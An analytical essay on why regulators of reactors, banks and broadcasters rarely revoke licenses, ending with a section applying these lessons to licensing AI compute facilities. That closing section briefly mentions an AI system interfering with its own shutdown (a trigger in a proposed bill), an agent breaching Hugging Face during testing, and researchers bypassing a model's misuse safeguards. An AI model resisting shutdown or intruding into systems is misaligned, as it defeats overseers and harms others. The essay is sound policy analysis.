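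The licensee may also have little money, especially if lenders avoid a business that could lose its license. It can still reach a settlement, as WABG's owner did when the FCC accepted $1,000 and a compliance plan. But a regulator has little reason to accept promises from a licensee it no longer trusts, which was the FDIC's problem with Daiwa.

An owner with neither money nor believable promises to offer can still offer to leave the business. It can keep most of its wealth if the law lets it sell. Otherwise it must give up the license for nothing, so it may as well fight on and collect the profits in the meantime.

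### What settlement leaves over

Revocations come from cases that were not settled, so they are an unrepresentative sample of serious violations. They probably include too many owners who were poor, distrusted or unusually confident of winning, and too few large companies with a lot to offer in a settlement.

The number of revocations is also a poor measure of how strong the threat was. If q rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in the original example, and both sides knew it, the most the licensee would pay would rise from $520 million to $920 million. The least the regulator would accept would rise only to $70 million. They would still settle, with no revocations.

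Settlement terms are better evidence. A licensee that gives up a great deal probably feared losing its license, while one that only promises to retrain its staff probably didn't, in which case the settlement isn't why it kept the license.

### Standard Chartered

Standard Chartered had offered $5 million to settle before New York's financial regulator, Benjamin Lawsky, threatened its license in August 2012, according to Weil's *StanC fought the Lawsky and the Lawsky won*. Eight days after the threat, the bank agreed to pay $340 million.

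The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39* (2012) accused the bank of removing the names of Iranian clients from about 60,000 payment messages and hiding this from regulators. When regulators asked in 2006 for a year of data on Iranian payments, the bank allegedly gave them four days' worth.

Lawsky ordered the bank to appear on August 15 and explain why it should keep its license and why he should not suspend its dollar payments business pending a formal revocation hearing. The New York branch processed about $190 billion in payments a day, so a suspension could have done enormous damage within weeks, and long hearings would not have protected the bank the way they protected RKO.

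Standard Chartered (2012) replied that over 99.9% of its Iranian transactions had followed the rules, that the rest came to less than $14 million, and that Lawsky had misread a federal regulation. But its shares lost more than a quarter of their value in 24 hours, as Fox Business' *Standard Chartered Fights Back on Iran Allegations* reported, and shareholders pressed managers to settle.

The Federal Reserve asked the New York office to report every few hours on whether it had enough cash. Depositors and trading partners showed no sign of leaving, so the immediate damage seems to have fallen mostly on shareholders.

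Settling could make sense for the bank even if the risk of revocation was slight, as Weil thought it was. The bank had made roughly $5 billion in profit in 2011. If losing its New York license would have cost it that much, a 7% chance of revocation was enough to justify paying $340 million.

Standard Chartered also accepted a monitor for at least two years and state examiners on site. American Banker's *Standard Chartered Pays $340M to End Enforcement Showdown* reports that the bank agreed the conduct involved at least $250 billion in transactions, but that New York's announcement did not mention an admission of wrongdoing. All $340 million went into New York State's general fund.

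#### Criticism from other regulators

Federal agencies had been investigating the same conduct for more than two years and were negotiating their own settlement. Lawsky's order "blindsided and angered" the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, according to News Sniffer's *New York Standard Chartered allegations 'blindsided' US Treasury*. New York had told other agencies in April that it planned to go ahead, so the surprise was probably about the timing and tone.

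Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, objected that one regulator had gone public while the others were still investigating. The day before the settlement, federal regulators asked Lawsky to drop the state's case and join a single agreement, but he refused, according to the Reuters report *StanCharts nemesis makes enemies* (Fin24, 2012).

The critics reasonably argued that a bank settling with one regulator has a reason to hold something back for its negotiations with the others. The Federal Reserve Board (2012) imposed its own $100 million penalty that December. But Lawsky settled quickly, and for $340 million, far more than many experts had expected. Senator Carl Levin, who had just led an investigation of HSBC, praised him for showing that a penalty need not take years to negotiate.

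#### The effect on the bank's behavior

The settlement seems to have been less successful at making the bank obey. According to Lawsky's order, the bank earned hundreds of millions of dollars in fees from the Iranian payments, so the $340 million settlement may have done little more than take back the profit.

Standard Chartered had made similar promises before. In 2004 it agreed with New York and the Federal Reserve to fix its money-laundering controls, and Lawsky accused it of misleading both regulators into ending that agreement in 2007. In August 2014 New York penalized it another $300 million for not fixing the problems covered by the 2012 settlement, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *NYDFS Announces Standard Chartered Bank To Suspend Dollar Clearing For High-Risk Clients* (2014). The bank also had to stop processing dollar payments for high-risk clients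 in Hong Kong.

A bank that has settled three times over similar failures could reasonably conclude that the usual penalty is a payment. New York's restriction on the Hong Kong business was harsher than accepting another promise from the bank, but the bank again kept its license.

### Selling a station under threat

Standard Chartered stayed in New York, but when a regulator wants the owner gone, the obvious deal is a sale. The FCC has rules about how much a departing owner can receive. Suppose a station and its license are worth $10 million and the owner is certain to lose the hearing.

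| Way out | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sale | $10 million |
| Discounted sale to a minority-controlled buyer | At most $7.5 million |
| Sale in bankruptcy | Nothing, or a minor benefit |
| Surrender or revocation | Nothing for the license |

#### The Jefferson Radio policy

The FCC normally refuses to let an owner transfer a license while the owner's fitness to hold it is in question, as General Tire found in 1977. The policy is named after a case about WIXI, a radio station in Irondale, Alabama. W. D. Frink, who held the station's permit, wanted to transfer it to a company that Frink owned with a former rival. In 1963 the FCC denied Frink a license and dismissed the transfer application, even though the company now proposed to exclude Frink.

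A federal appeals court upheld the decision in *Jefferson Radio Co. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1964), where Judge Bastian reasoned that Frink no longer had anything to transfer.

The policy is meant to deter owners from breaking the rules and then trying to "sell out from under a potential disqualification", a phrase quoted in the FCC's *Comment Sought on Application to Assign Licenses Under Second Thursday Doctrine* (2013). Without the policy, an owner could break the rules, wait to see whether the FCC noticed, and sell for $10 million if it did. Under the policy, an owner with an even chance of losing the hearing faces an expected loss of $5 million plus legal costs.

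The policy therefore gives owners a much stronger reason to obey the rules, but it gives those already in trouble a reason to contest the case rather than sell, as RKO did until the FCC urged it to sell.

#### Discounted sales to minority buyers

In 1978 the FCC created an exception called the distress sale, which let an owner facing a hearing sell to a minority-controlled buyer for no more than 75% of fair market value. According to *Shurberg Broadcasting of Hartford, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the owner could either risk the hearing or sell beforehand and keep part of the license's value.

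For the $10 million station, a distress sale at the highest permitted price costs the owner $2.5 million. If a hearing would cost $1 million in legal fees, the owner should sell whenever it thinks its chance of losing is above 15%. The owners who go to a hearing will mostly be those who expect to win, so an agency that loses many hearings may still have had strong cases against the owners who sold.

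The exception weakened deterrence most for the worst offenders. An owner certain to lose its license could cut its loss from $10 million to $2.5 million, while an owner with a 10% chance of losing it gained nothing from the option. In return, the FCC could avoid a long hearing and put a new owner in charge sooner.

Faith Center, which owned a television station in Hartford, Connecticut, failed twice to complete a distress sale before the FCC approved one to Astroline. Alan Shurberg, who wanted the channel, challenged the distress sale policy, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the policy in 1990. According to the FCC, Shurberg later accused Astroline of lying about being minority-controlled.

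#### Sales in bankruptcy

The other exception protects creditors. Under the Second Thursday doctrine, which dates from 1970 and is named after a bankrupt licensee, the FCC may approve a sale if the people accused of misconduct will have no part in running the station. They must also gain nothing from the sale, or so little that fairness to innocent creditors matters more.

Family Broadcasting, which owned WSTX AM and FM in the US Virgin Islands, tried both exceptions. In 2001 it admitted misconduct that included misleading the FCC, and an administrative law judge ordered the stations' licenses revoked. Family then proposed a distress sale, but FCC staff refused it in 2003 because of the misconduct. After Family went bankrupt, the commissioners let it sell to the same buyer and ended the revocation case, as they explained in the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010).

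The creditors, mostly tax authorities, were due about $284,000. Without the sale, they would have recovered almost nothing, and both stations would have gone off the air until the FCC could auction the frequencies. Family's owners gave up any share of the money. The stations count as exits under pressure, although a judge had twice ruled that they should lose their licenses.

Bankruptcy can also keep an owner's crimes from ending in a revocation. In 1994 a California court convicted Frederick Cote, the sole owner of the company that held KOLA's license, of murder and three other felonies. The company had defaulted on a $500,000 loan, and a court had put a receiver in charge of its property. FCC staff let the receiver sell the station on condition that Cote gained nothing, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1996). Roger Wahl's crimes did lead to a revocation, and part of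 the difference may be that Cote's company had an unpaid lender.

The FCC applies the condition about benefits fairly strictly. In 2014 it refused to let the bankrupt company Maritime Communications/Land Mobile sell its radio licenses. The FCC suspected the company of hiding the business interests of Donald DePriest, its owner's husband, to get a discount in a license auction. DePriest had personally guaranteed at least $8 million of the company's debts, and a sale would probably have paid them off, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2014).

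They did let one application go forward separately, from a California rail authority that needed frequencies for a system to prevent train crashes. Electric, oil and gas companies asked for the same treatment and didn't get it.

Guilty owners keep almost nothing under the bankruptcy exception, so it should do much less than distress sales to weaken their incentive to obey the rules. Its main effect is probably on lenders, because a bank that expects to be repaid even if the FCC finds the owner unfit has less reason to check how the owner behaves.

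### The surrender of KDND

On January 12, 2007, Entercom's Sacramento radio station, KDND, held an on-air contest called "Hold Your Wee for a Wii". Contestants drank water without urinating for a chance to win a game console. One of them, Jennifer Strange, died of water intoxication, and a jury later awarded her family $16.5 million.

In 2016 the FCC ordered a hearing on whether to renew Entercom's license for the station. The hearing was to examine whether Entercom had understood the danger, failed to warn contestants, or put entertainment ahead of their safety. Entercom surrendered the license on February 3, 2017, before the hearing, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017).

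John Garziglia, a broadcast lawyer, told Radio Ink that he could not recall another owner voluntarily surrendering a license in a major market. Jefferson Radio helps explain why Entercom did not sell instead. The Media Action Center, the watchdog group that was the petitioner in the case, thought that only the pending hearing could explain the surrender (*Victory Entercom Relinquishes KDND*, 2017).

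Entercom was in a hurry because it needed the FCC to approve its merger with CBS Radio. A spokesperson said it was giving up the license to help get that approval on time, according to Hits Daily Double's *Rumor Mill*. RAMP's *Entercom Shutting Down KDND/Sacramento* reported that the merger also required Entercom to dispose of four FM stations in Sacramento. If KDND was worth $25 million, for example, surrendering the license made sense once the hearing risked costing Entercom more than that by delaying the merger.

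Entercom's pending merger gave the FCC much more leverage than a case against one station normally would. An owner with no merger pending might have fought for years, and even Entercom spent heavily on lawyers before it gave up.

The FCC could hardly have given KDND itself a stronger incentive to obey. The judge wrote that Entercom had accepted "the severest penalty of a renewal case". The company also agreed to repay the Media Action Center's hearing expenses, which should make other outsiders more willing to bring such cases. But Entercom had run the station for ten years after Strange's death, and it still had five others in Sacramento, because the FCC considers losing one station to be generally a sufficient penalty.

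Listeners lost the station too. In an update after the surrender, RadioInsight's *KDND License Renewal Hearing to Be Held Before Administrative Law Judge* (2016) predicted that the frequency would stay silent for at least three to five years. A sale would have punished Entercom less, but a new owner could have kept the station on the air.

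## Which explanation fits the record

Entercom surrendered KDND's license when it faced a hearing and had a merger to protect, so its exit, like most single cases, fits more than one explanation of why regulators rarely revoke licenses. Looking for situations where the explanations predict different outcomes helps show which ones matter most.

Earlier sections covered three explanations for why revocation is rare: procedure and court risk, third-party harm, and settlement. Another is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. The last is compliance, in which licensees follow the rules because they believe the threat of revocation, so the regulator seldom has to carry it out. Rare revocation would be a sign of failure if capture explains it, but of success if compliance does.

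Each explanation predicts something that the others do not:

- **Procedure and court risk:** Regulators take licenses wherever the law gives them a quick and safe way to do it.
- **Third-party harm:** Regulators remove even a large licensee once someone else can serve its customers.
- **Settlement:** Serious violators who keep their licenses give up something costly in return.
- **Capture:** The agency is lenient even when its case is strong and closure would hurt few people, and it resists outsiders who bring it evidence.
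- **Compliance:** Serious violations are rare, and they become more common if the threat weakens.

Compliance can't fully explain why licenses are almost never revoked, because TD Bank, HSBC and the owners of reactors with Red findings all kept their licenses despite serious violations. It could still explain why the many licensees who never came close to a serious violation kept theirs.

The table shows which explanations predict four patterns in the record.

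| Pattern | Procedure | Third-party harm | Settlement | Capture | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small licensees lose licenses more often | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Failed banks lose charters quickly, convicted banks keep them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Reactors shut for a year or more keep their licenses | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Courts and rivals pushed the major broadcast cases | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |

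### Small and large licensees

Small licensees can't afford long cases, have fewer customers who would be harmed by a revocation, have less to offer in a settlement and have fewer allies in Congress. Each of these four explanations predicts that small licensees will lose their licenses more often, so that pattern does little to distinguish between them.

The compliance explanation also predicts this if small licensees break more rules, and in broadcasting they may have. In *Reluctant Regulators* (1978), Cole and Oettinger, a former FCC consultant and a trade reporter, found that the main offenders among fined stations were commercial radio stations in towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Commercial television stations received less than 5% of fines, though they made up about 9% of all commercial stations. Many fines were for technical violations, which a large station with a good engineer could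 easily avoid.

But the FCC also seems to have treated some large owners more leniently for the same or worse conduct. WIFE, Don Burden's AM and FM stations in Indianapolis, cheated advertisers out of more than $6,000 while on a one-year probationary license. In September 1969 the FCC voted four to three to give the stations short renewals, and it imposed no fine. On the same day, it fined a station in Puerto Rico $7,500 for technical violations and false logs. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who dissented, argued that the wealthier a broadcaster became, the more immune it was to regulation. Burden still lost all his stations in 1975.

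Cole and Oettinger suggest two reasons for this caution. An owner with stations in several cities has many members of Congress to complain to, and a major case ties up staff lawyers and is certain to go to court. Political pressure and court risk both predict this caution. William Ray, a veteran FCC staff member, sometimes recommended a fine rather than a hearing because he expected the hearing to end in a fine anyway. By then, he explained, there would be six new commissioners who knew nothing about the case.

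Harm to viewers and listeners is a weaker explanation. New applicants usually came forward quickly, and the FCC could let a group of them run the station in the meantime, sometimes for five or six years. Workers were harder to protect. When the FCC shut down Burden's Omaha station in 1976, the CBS Evening News showed employees who were losing their jobs.

### Failed and convicted banks

The contrast between failed and convicted banks looks like good evidence that procedure explains why revocations are rare. The Comptroller can put a failed bank into receivership overnight, but ending a charter over misconduct takes a hearing or a lawsuit.

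If slow hearings were the only obstacle, though, regulators would probably have started a few. Instead, prosecutors charged TD's bank with a crime that did not require a hearing. Officials seem to have feared what a hearing would do to the bank, or to have thought the settlement was enough.

Third-party harm and settlement both predict that regulators will close failed banks more readily than convicted ones. A convicted bank has customers who might suffer if it closed, and it can offer billions of dollars to settle. A failed bank has nothing to offer, and its customers are usually better off with a new bank. The best test would be a rich lawbreaking bank that few people depended on, and Daiwa came close. Regulators expelled it, which favors third-party harm, but they also thought its promises were worthless, so the settlement explanation would predict expulsion too.

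Closures of failed banks are only weak evidence against regulatory capture, because even a captured regulator might close them. Healthy banks pay the premiums that finance deposit insurance, so the industry as a whole may want regulators to close failing banks before the losses grow.

### Reactor shutdowns

The long shutdowns are the best evidence against the simple form of capture, in which the agency serves reactor owners. Such an agency would be unlikely to keep plants shut for a year or more, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars each. A milder form is still plausible, in which staff give too much weight to the owner's costs, as the NRC's Inspector General concluded they did at Davis-Besse.

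Third-party harm doesn't explain the pattern very well either, because customers lose a plant's electricity during a shutdown as they would after a revocation, though for less time. Procedure explains it better, because the NRC can shut a dangerous plant before holding a hearing. Settlement also explains it better, because an owner who wants to restart has to offer repairs and outside oversight.

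The simplest reading, as in the revocation test, is that regulators rarely revoke a license because doing so would add little once the plant is shut down. None of the five explanations quite covers this. If so, revocation should be rarest where the regulator has a strong alternative, even if the agency is strict, the courts are quick and nobody depends on the plant.

### Who pushed the broadcast cases

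The evidence for regulatory capture is strongest in broadcasting. The FCC twice renewed WLBT's license despite the church's evidence. Fear of losing in court can't explain the renewals, because the FCC lost in court for granting them. Fear of depriving viewers of a station can't explain them either, since WLBT stayed on the air when it changed hands.

An understaffed agency would also leave outsiders to find violations, as the FCC did, but it should welcome their evidence. The FCC instead put the burden of proof on the church.

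Other evidence also suggests capture. Cole and Oettinger report that the FCC generally punished business offenses, such as sending advertisers false bills, rather than practices that upset only the audience. They also cite a congressional staff study of 19 FCC appointments between 1960 and 1976. Ten of the appointees had worked in business or legal jobs that furthered industry interests, and only one had a record of promoting consumer or similar causes. Neither fact proves capture. The FCC had few clear rules about how stations should treat audiences, partly because of the First Amendment, and people who understand broadcasting have often worked in it.

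Outsiders usually failed, too. From July 1968 to May 1977 they filed 360 petitions against renewals. At most 20 led to hearings, and the FCC refused renewal to only one licensee as a result, Alabama's educational television commission. Some of the petitions may have been weak. In the case the FCC treated as a test, against WMAL-TV in Washington, a federal appeals court agreed with the agency that no hearing was necessary.

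The pattern may partly reflect which cases are famous, since those are mostly the ones that reached the courts. The FCC also took away 25 licenses in fiscal years 1975 to 1977, and in 1980 it went further against RKO than the appeals court would allow. Regulatory capture fits the FCC's conduct in the 1960s much better than its action against RKO.

### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator that almost never revokes a license might still depend on its power to do so. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, describe a good regulator's penalties as a pyramid. The regulator begins at the wide base and moves up a level when a business refuses to cooperate:

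1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil fine
4. Criminal prosecution
5. Suspension of the license
6. Revocation of the license

The regulator becomes lenient again once the business cooperates. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential enforcement model of recent years. The levels vary by industry, and Ayres and Braithwaite say this list might not suit banking.

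In this theory, the threat of revocation makes milder penalties work. A licensee pays a fine partly because refusing could lead to something worse. The more severe the harshest penalty, the more cases should end with mild measures, so an effective regulator might hardly ever revoke a license.

According to the theory, revocation is also needed to stop owners who would defy orders even if fined. Regulators told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who so resented government orders that they let the government close their facilities rather than obey.

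Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* draws on a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. One group, which Braithwaite calls "Benign Big Guns", had enormous powers and almost never used them. It included the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, which could shut a station by revoking its license but was known for "regulation by raised eyebrows". Braithwaite acknowledges that the data can't show how well these agencies achieved their goals. A captured agency would also leave large powers unused, so the study doesn't separate capture from effective deterrence.

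#### A penalty too severe to use

The main objection is that a penalty deters no one if it is so severe that nobody expects the regulator to impose it. Braithwaite accepts this for agencies whose only real power is over the license. He argues that taking a television station off the air is politically impossible except for the most extraordinary offenses, so the threat has little credibility.

Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to a jury that refuses to convict rapists because the sentence is death. They propose adding penalties in between. The FCC's main step between a fine of at most $10,000 and the loss of a license was the short renewal, but Cole and Oettinger report that it seldom brought the closer scrutiny it was supposed to. The NRC has had the shutdown, which is much harsher than a short renewal.

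However, intermediate penalties don't completely solve the problem, because a licensee at the fifth level has no further penalty to fear if it is sure the regulator will never go to the sixth.

But the chance of revocation need not be large to deter violations. Let p be the chance that a violation leads to revocation, V the value of the license and c the money saved by breaking the rule. If revocation is the only penalty, a licensee that cares only about money will obey when pV is greater than c. If breaking a rule saves $5 million, p must be above 0.5% for a license worth $1 billion and above 5% for one worth $100 million.

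A rare penalty can therefore deter the owner of a very valuable license. But large licensees, who have the most to lose, also have the best reasons to think that p, the chance of revocation, is close to zero. A public defeat for the agency can lower p for every licensee, and Ayres and Braithwaite warn that an agency that rarely uses its greatest power is vulnerable the first time it tries. The FCC's failed early review of ABC's licenses may have lowered p in this way.

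*Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* rejects the "big gun" idea as a general theory of social action. It relies on research showing that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, and that a violent wing makes a peaceful movement less effective. This evidence has little bearing on licensing, because revoking a bank's charter is very unlike armed struggle.

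### Does the threat change behavior?

No study seems to have directly measured how much the threat of losing a license reduces serious violations by reactor owners, banks or broadcasters.

The closest evidence is a survey of 527 station managers that GAO published in 1979. Between 60% and 66% said the possibility of a rival application for their license had little or no influence on how they studied community needs, chose programs or handled equal employment. Less than 15% reported a large influence on any of these. Under 1% had ever faced a rival application.

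The survey suggests that comparative hearings did little to improve ordinary stations, but it is weaker evidence about whether the risk of losing a license deterred misconduct. Its questions were about losing to a better applicant, and a manager could ignore that risk and still be afraid to lie to the FCC. Managers who disliked comparative hearings also had a reason to deny that the hearings did any good.

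Petitions from the public did change some stations' behavior. In the same survey, 14 of the 24 managers who had made agreements with citizen groups said the agreement was definitely or probably necessary to avoid or settle a petition against the license. In a case the FCC reviewed in 1977, a broadcaster promised to end its joint ownership of a television station and a local newspaper within four years. The citizen group then supported renewal, the FCC canceled the hearing it had ordered, and the broadcaster kept its license.

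Stations may also have adjusted their promises to avoid close review. From 1973, the FCC had minimum percentages for certain kinds of programs, and if a station proposed less without a good reason, its application went to the commissioners. Only 3% of the 226 television stations GAO sampled proposed less than 5% news and public affairs. For local programs, where the 5% minimum took effect only after most of the sampled stations had applied, 18% proposed less. The difference is some evidence that stations adjusted their promises, but the average station proposed 12.4% news and public affairs, so most would probably have met the minimum anyway. These figures are also for promises, which stations did not always keep.

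The statistical evidence is stronger for the middle of the pyramid. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, modeled how industrial plants decide when to invest in pollution controls if regulators treat repeat offenders more harshly. They estimated that ending this escalation would raise pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that keeping damage constant would require 519% more in fines. These estimates come from a model. They also support escalation in general rather than the threat of closure, because the penalties were fines and an official label for the worst violators.

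#### Do convicted companies fail?

Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tests whether officials are right to fear that a severe penalty will destroy a company. Many prosecutors and scholars drew that lesson from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its prosecution in the Enron scandal. Markoff looked at what happened to publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010.

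A draft of Markoff's study covered 51 convicted public companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*. Of these, 36 were still in business and on the same stock exchange, with no merger or change of name. Another 11 had merged or been bought on good terms. Four had failed, but Markoff concluded that none failed because of the conviction.

That is good evidence that an ordinary conviction rarely destroys a public company, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. If each conviction had a 5% chance of destroying the company, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no such failures among 51.

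The sample is also probably biased toward companies that could survive. Prosecutors gave deferred prosecution agreements to some of the companies they were most worried about, and those companies never entered the study. Most convicted companies also don't need a federal license to exist. Markoff would keep these agreements for companies whose core business a conviction might threaten, and a bank facing a charter hearing could be one of them. The study therefore weakens the third-party harm argument for leniency more for ordinary companies than for banks.

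It is also unclear whether settlements make companies behave better afterward. *Crime and Punishment*, a study comparing guilty pleas with deferred prosecution agreements, notes that there was little empirical evidence on how they affect later conduct.

### What rarity can show

As the counting example showed, a low revocation rate across all licensees fits an effective agency as well as a weak one. It rules out only an agency that revokes licenses routinely.

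The revocation rate among serious violators is more useful. None of the four reactors with Red findings in the NRC sample lost its license. If the NRC revoked licenses in half of such cases, the chance of that result would be 6%. If it revoked them in 2% of cases, the chance would be 92%. The record therefore favors the lower rate by about 15 to 1.

A regulator that almost never revokes the licenses of serious violators may still be effective, because its milder penalties may work. The better test is whether the violation stops after the milder penalty. Millstone's owner could not restart its reactors until it had shown the NRC that its programs worked, whereas New York penalized Standard Chartered again only two years after their 2012 settlement.

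## What the record predicts for licensed AI compute facilities

No government seems to require a license to run an AI compute facility the way the NRC requires one to run a reactor. Owners need permits for things like construction and backup generators, but an official who thinks the AI inside a building is dangerous has no operating license to revoke. Predictions about such a license have to rely on older industries and on one episode in June 2026, when the US government forced an AI company to withdraw its two newest models.

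### The law in December 2026

Members of Congress have proposed a good deal of regulation for data centers and advanced AI, but none of the main data-center bills would require a license to operate a facility, so none has a clause for revoking one.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that never passed, would have required very little of data centers. Owners of facilities that could perform 10^20 operations per second would have had to report their names and the facilities' locations, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. Its rules for AI models were stricter. A new office in the Commerce Department could have banned the release of a model that posed serious chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risks, and anyone who knowingly defied the ban could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

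Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed several laws, including one requiring federal approval of AI products before release. The bill covers any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any facility above 20 megawatts that has the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI.

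Existing facilities could keep running. The closest thing to a revocation clause in the U.S. Senate bill lets the Secretary of Energy enforce reporting by "conditioning future permitting on compliance with this section", which could affect only an owner's future projects. The ban on upgrades could matter more, because AI chips become outdated within a few years. The bill doesn't make clear whether replacing them counts as upgrading. If it does, existing facilities would slowly fall behind.

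Other bills rely on disclosure. Senator Mark Warner's bill would require data centers of 25 megawatts or more to publish their water and electricity use, and would fine those that knowingly fail to do so up to $100,000 a day (King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026)). A House bill would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 megawatts (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026)). The data-center bill that the House passed in September was about energy costs (CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*).

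#### A power to suspend AI systems

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closest to a suspension clause, though for AI systems rather than facilities. It would work like this:

1. The Department of Homeland Security determines that a serious incident has occurred. Examples are an AI system interfering with its own shutdown, or unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage.
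2. The department may order the company to restrict the system or shut it down.
3. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but "such petition does not stay such order".
4. The department has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
5. The company can also take the order to the D.C. Circuit.

Under Representative Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill, defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends, but it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

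Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not have applied to this breach. A facility license could fill this gap because it would cover any system run in the building, released or not.

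#### Permission in practice

The U.S. government already has some control over facilities through their chips. A January 2025 rule set up a system for approving data centers abroad, on the condition that the computing power for training leading models stayed in a few countries (Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*). The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

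In March 2026, officials drafted a broader rule that would require US approval for chip purchases almost anywhere, according to Capacity's *Washington* (2026). Buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would face a fairly simple review, while larger buyers might have to accept site visits. Refusing new chips to an existing facility would work like a slow nonrenewal, because the facility could keep running but would become less useful each year.

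An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers show the government their most capable AI models before release. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the system is licensing in practice. It points out that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it broadly only after officials agreed.

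The critics are right about the pressure, but the framework is not a license in the ordinary sense, because a developer could refuse to take part without breaking the law. That may leave companies worse off. A company that follows an informal request does not get the written notice, chance to comply and hearing that a licensee normally has a right to. It may not even know the rules, because the White House finalized the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

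The administration has otherwise stayed with self-regulation. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On December 4 the Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing the White House, reported that companies would set minimum oversight standards by January 31, 2027 (*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*).

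### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released two Claude models on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export license before letting any foreign person use either model. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The company could not check users' nationalities that quickly, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

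The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers got Fable back the next day. The interruption lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised officials earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government tests. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

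The legal basis for the order was shaky. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export, and it had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked this power. Anthropic still negotiated rather than sue, and the lawsuit came from a customer with staff in Canada, the legal technology company Legion.

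A company with a decent case therefore gave up the chance to win in court to get its product back quickly. Standard Chartered had settled within eight days in 2012 for much the same reason. The order may also have been harsher than the danger justified. In Anthropic's tests, several older and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

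### Comparing a compute facility with a reactor, a bank and a station

| Factor | Reactor | Bank | Station | Compute facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost per site | Billions of dollars | Fairly low | Low compared with the license's value | Tens of billions for a gigawatt campus |
| Life of the equipment | Decades | Matters little | Many years | A few years for chips, decades for buildings |
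| Can the business move? | No | Accounts can | To another studio | Software can in hours or days, chips in weeks |
| Number of operators | Dozens | Thousands | Thousands | A few very large ones, many small ones |
| Who depends on it | Electricity users | Depositors and borrowers | Audiences | Users of its models, if it serves any |
| Who could step in | Other power plants | Another bank | A new owner on the same channel | Facilities with spare chips |
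| Speed of the worst harm | Hours | Months or years | Months or years | Possibly minutes |
| Free-speech claim | Weak | Weak | Strong | Plausible |
| Courts' deference on security | Some | Little | Little | Probably a lot |

AI compute involves far more money than the older industries. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year. In November, it reported that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

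A regulator should ignore an owner's stranded costs, but commitments on this scale also involve lenders, landlords and power companies. If closing one campus made lenders doubt the others, the damage would count as third-party harm. British officials made the same argument about HSBC, and nobody could test it in either case.

The biggest difference is that an AI developer can copy a model to another data center, while a reactor owner cannot move its reaction to another plant. Anthropic offered Fable 5 directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so revoking one data center's license would probably not have withdrawn the model. The Commerce Department's order worked because it applied to the model wherever it ran. Chips can move too, although a large cluster needs a lot of power and cooling at its new site.

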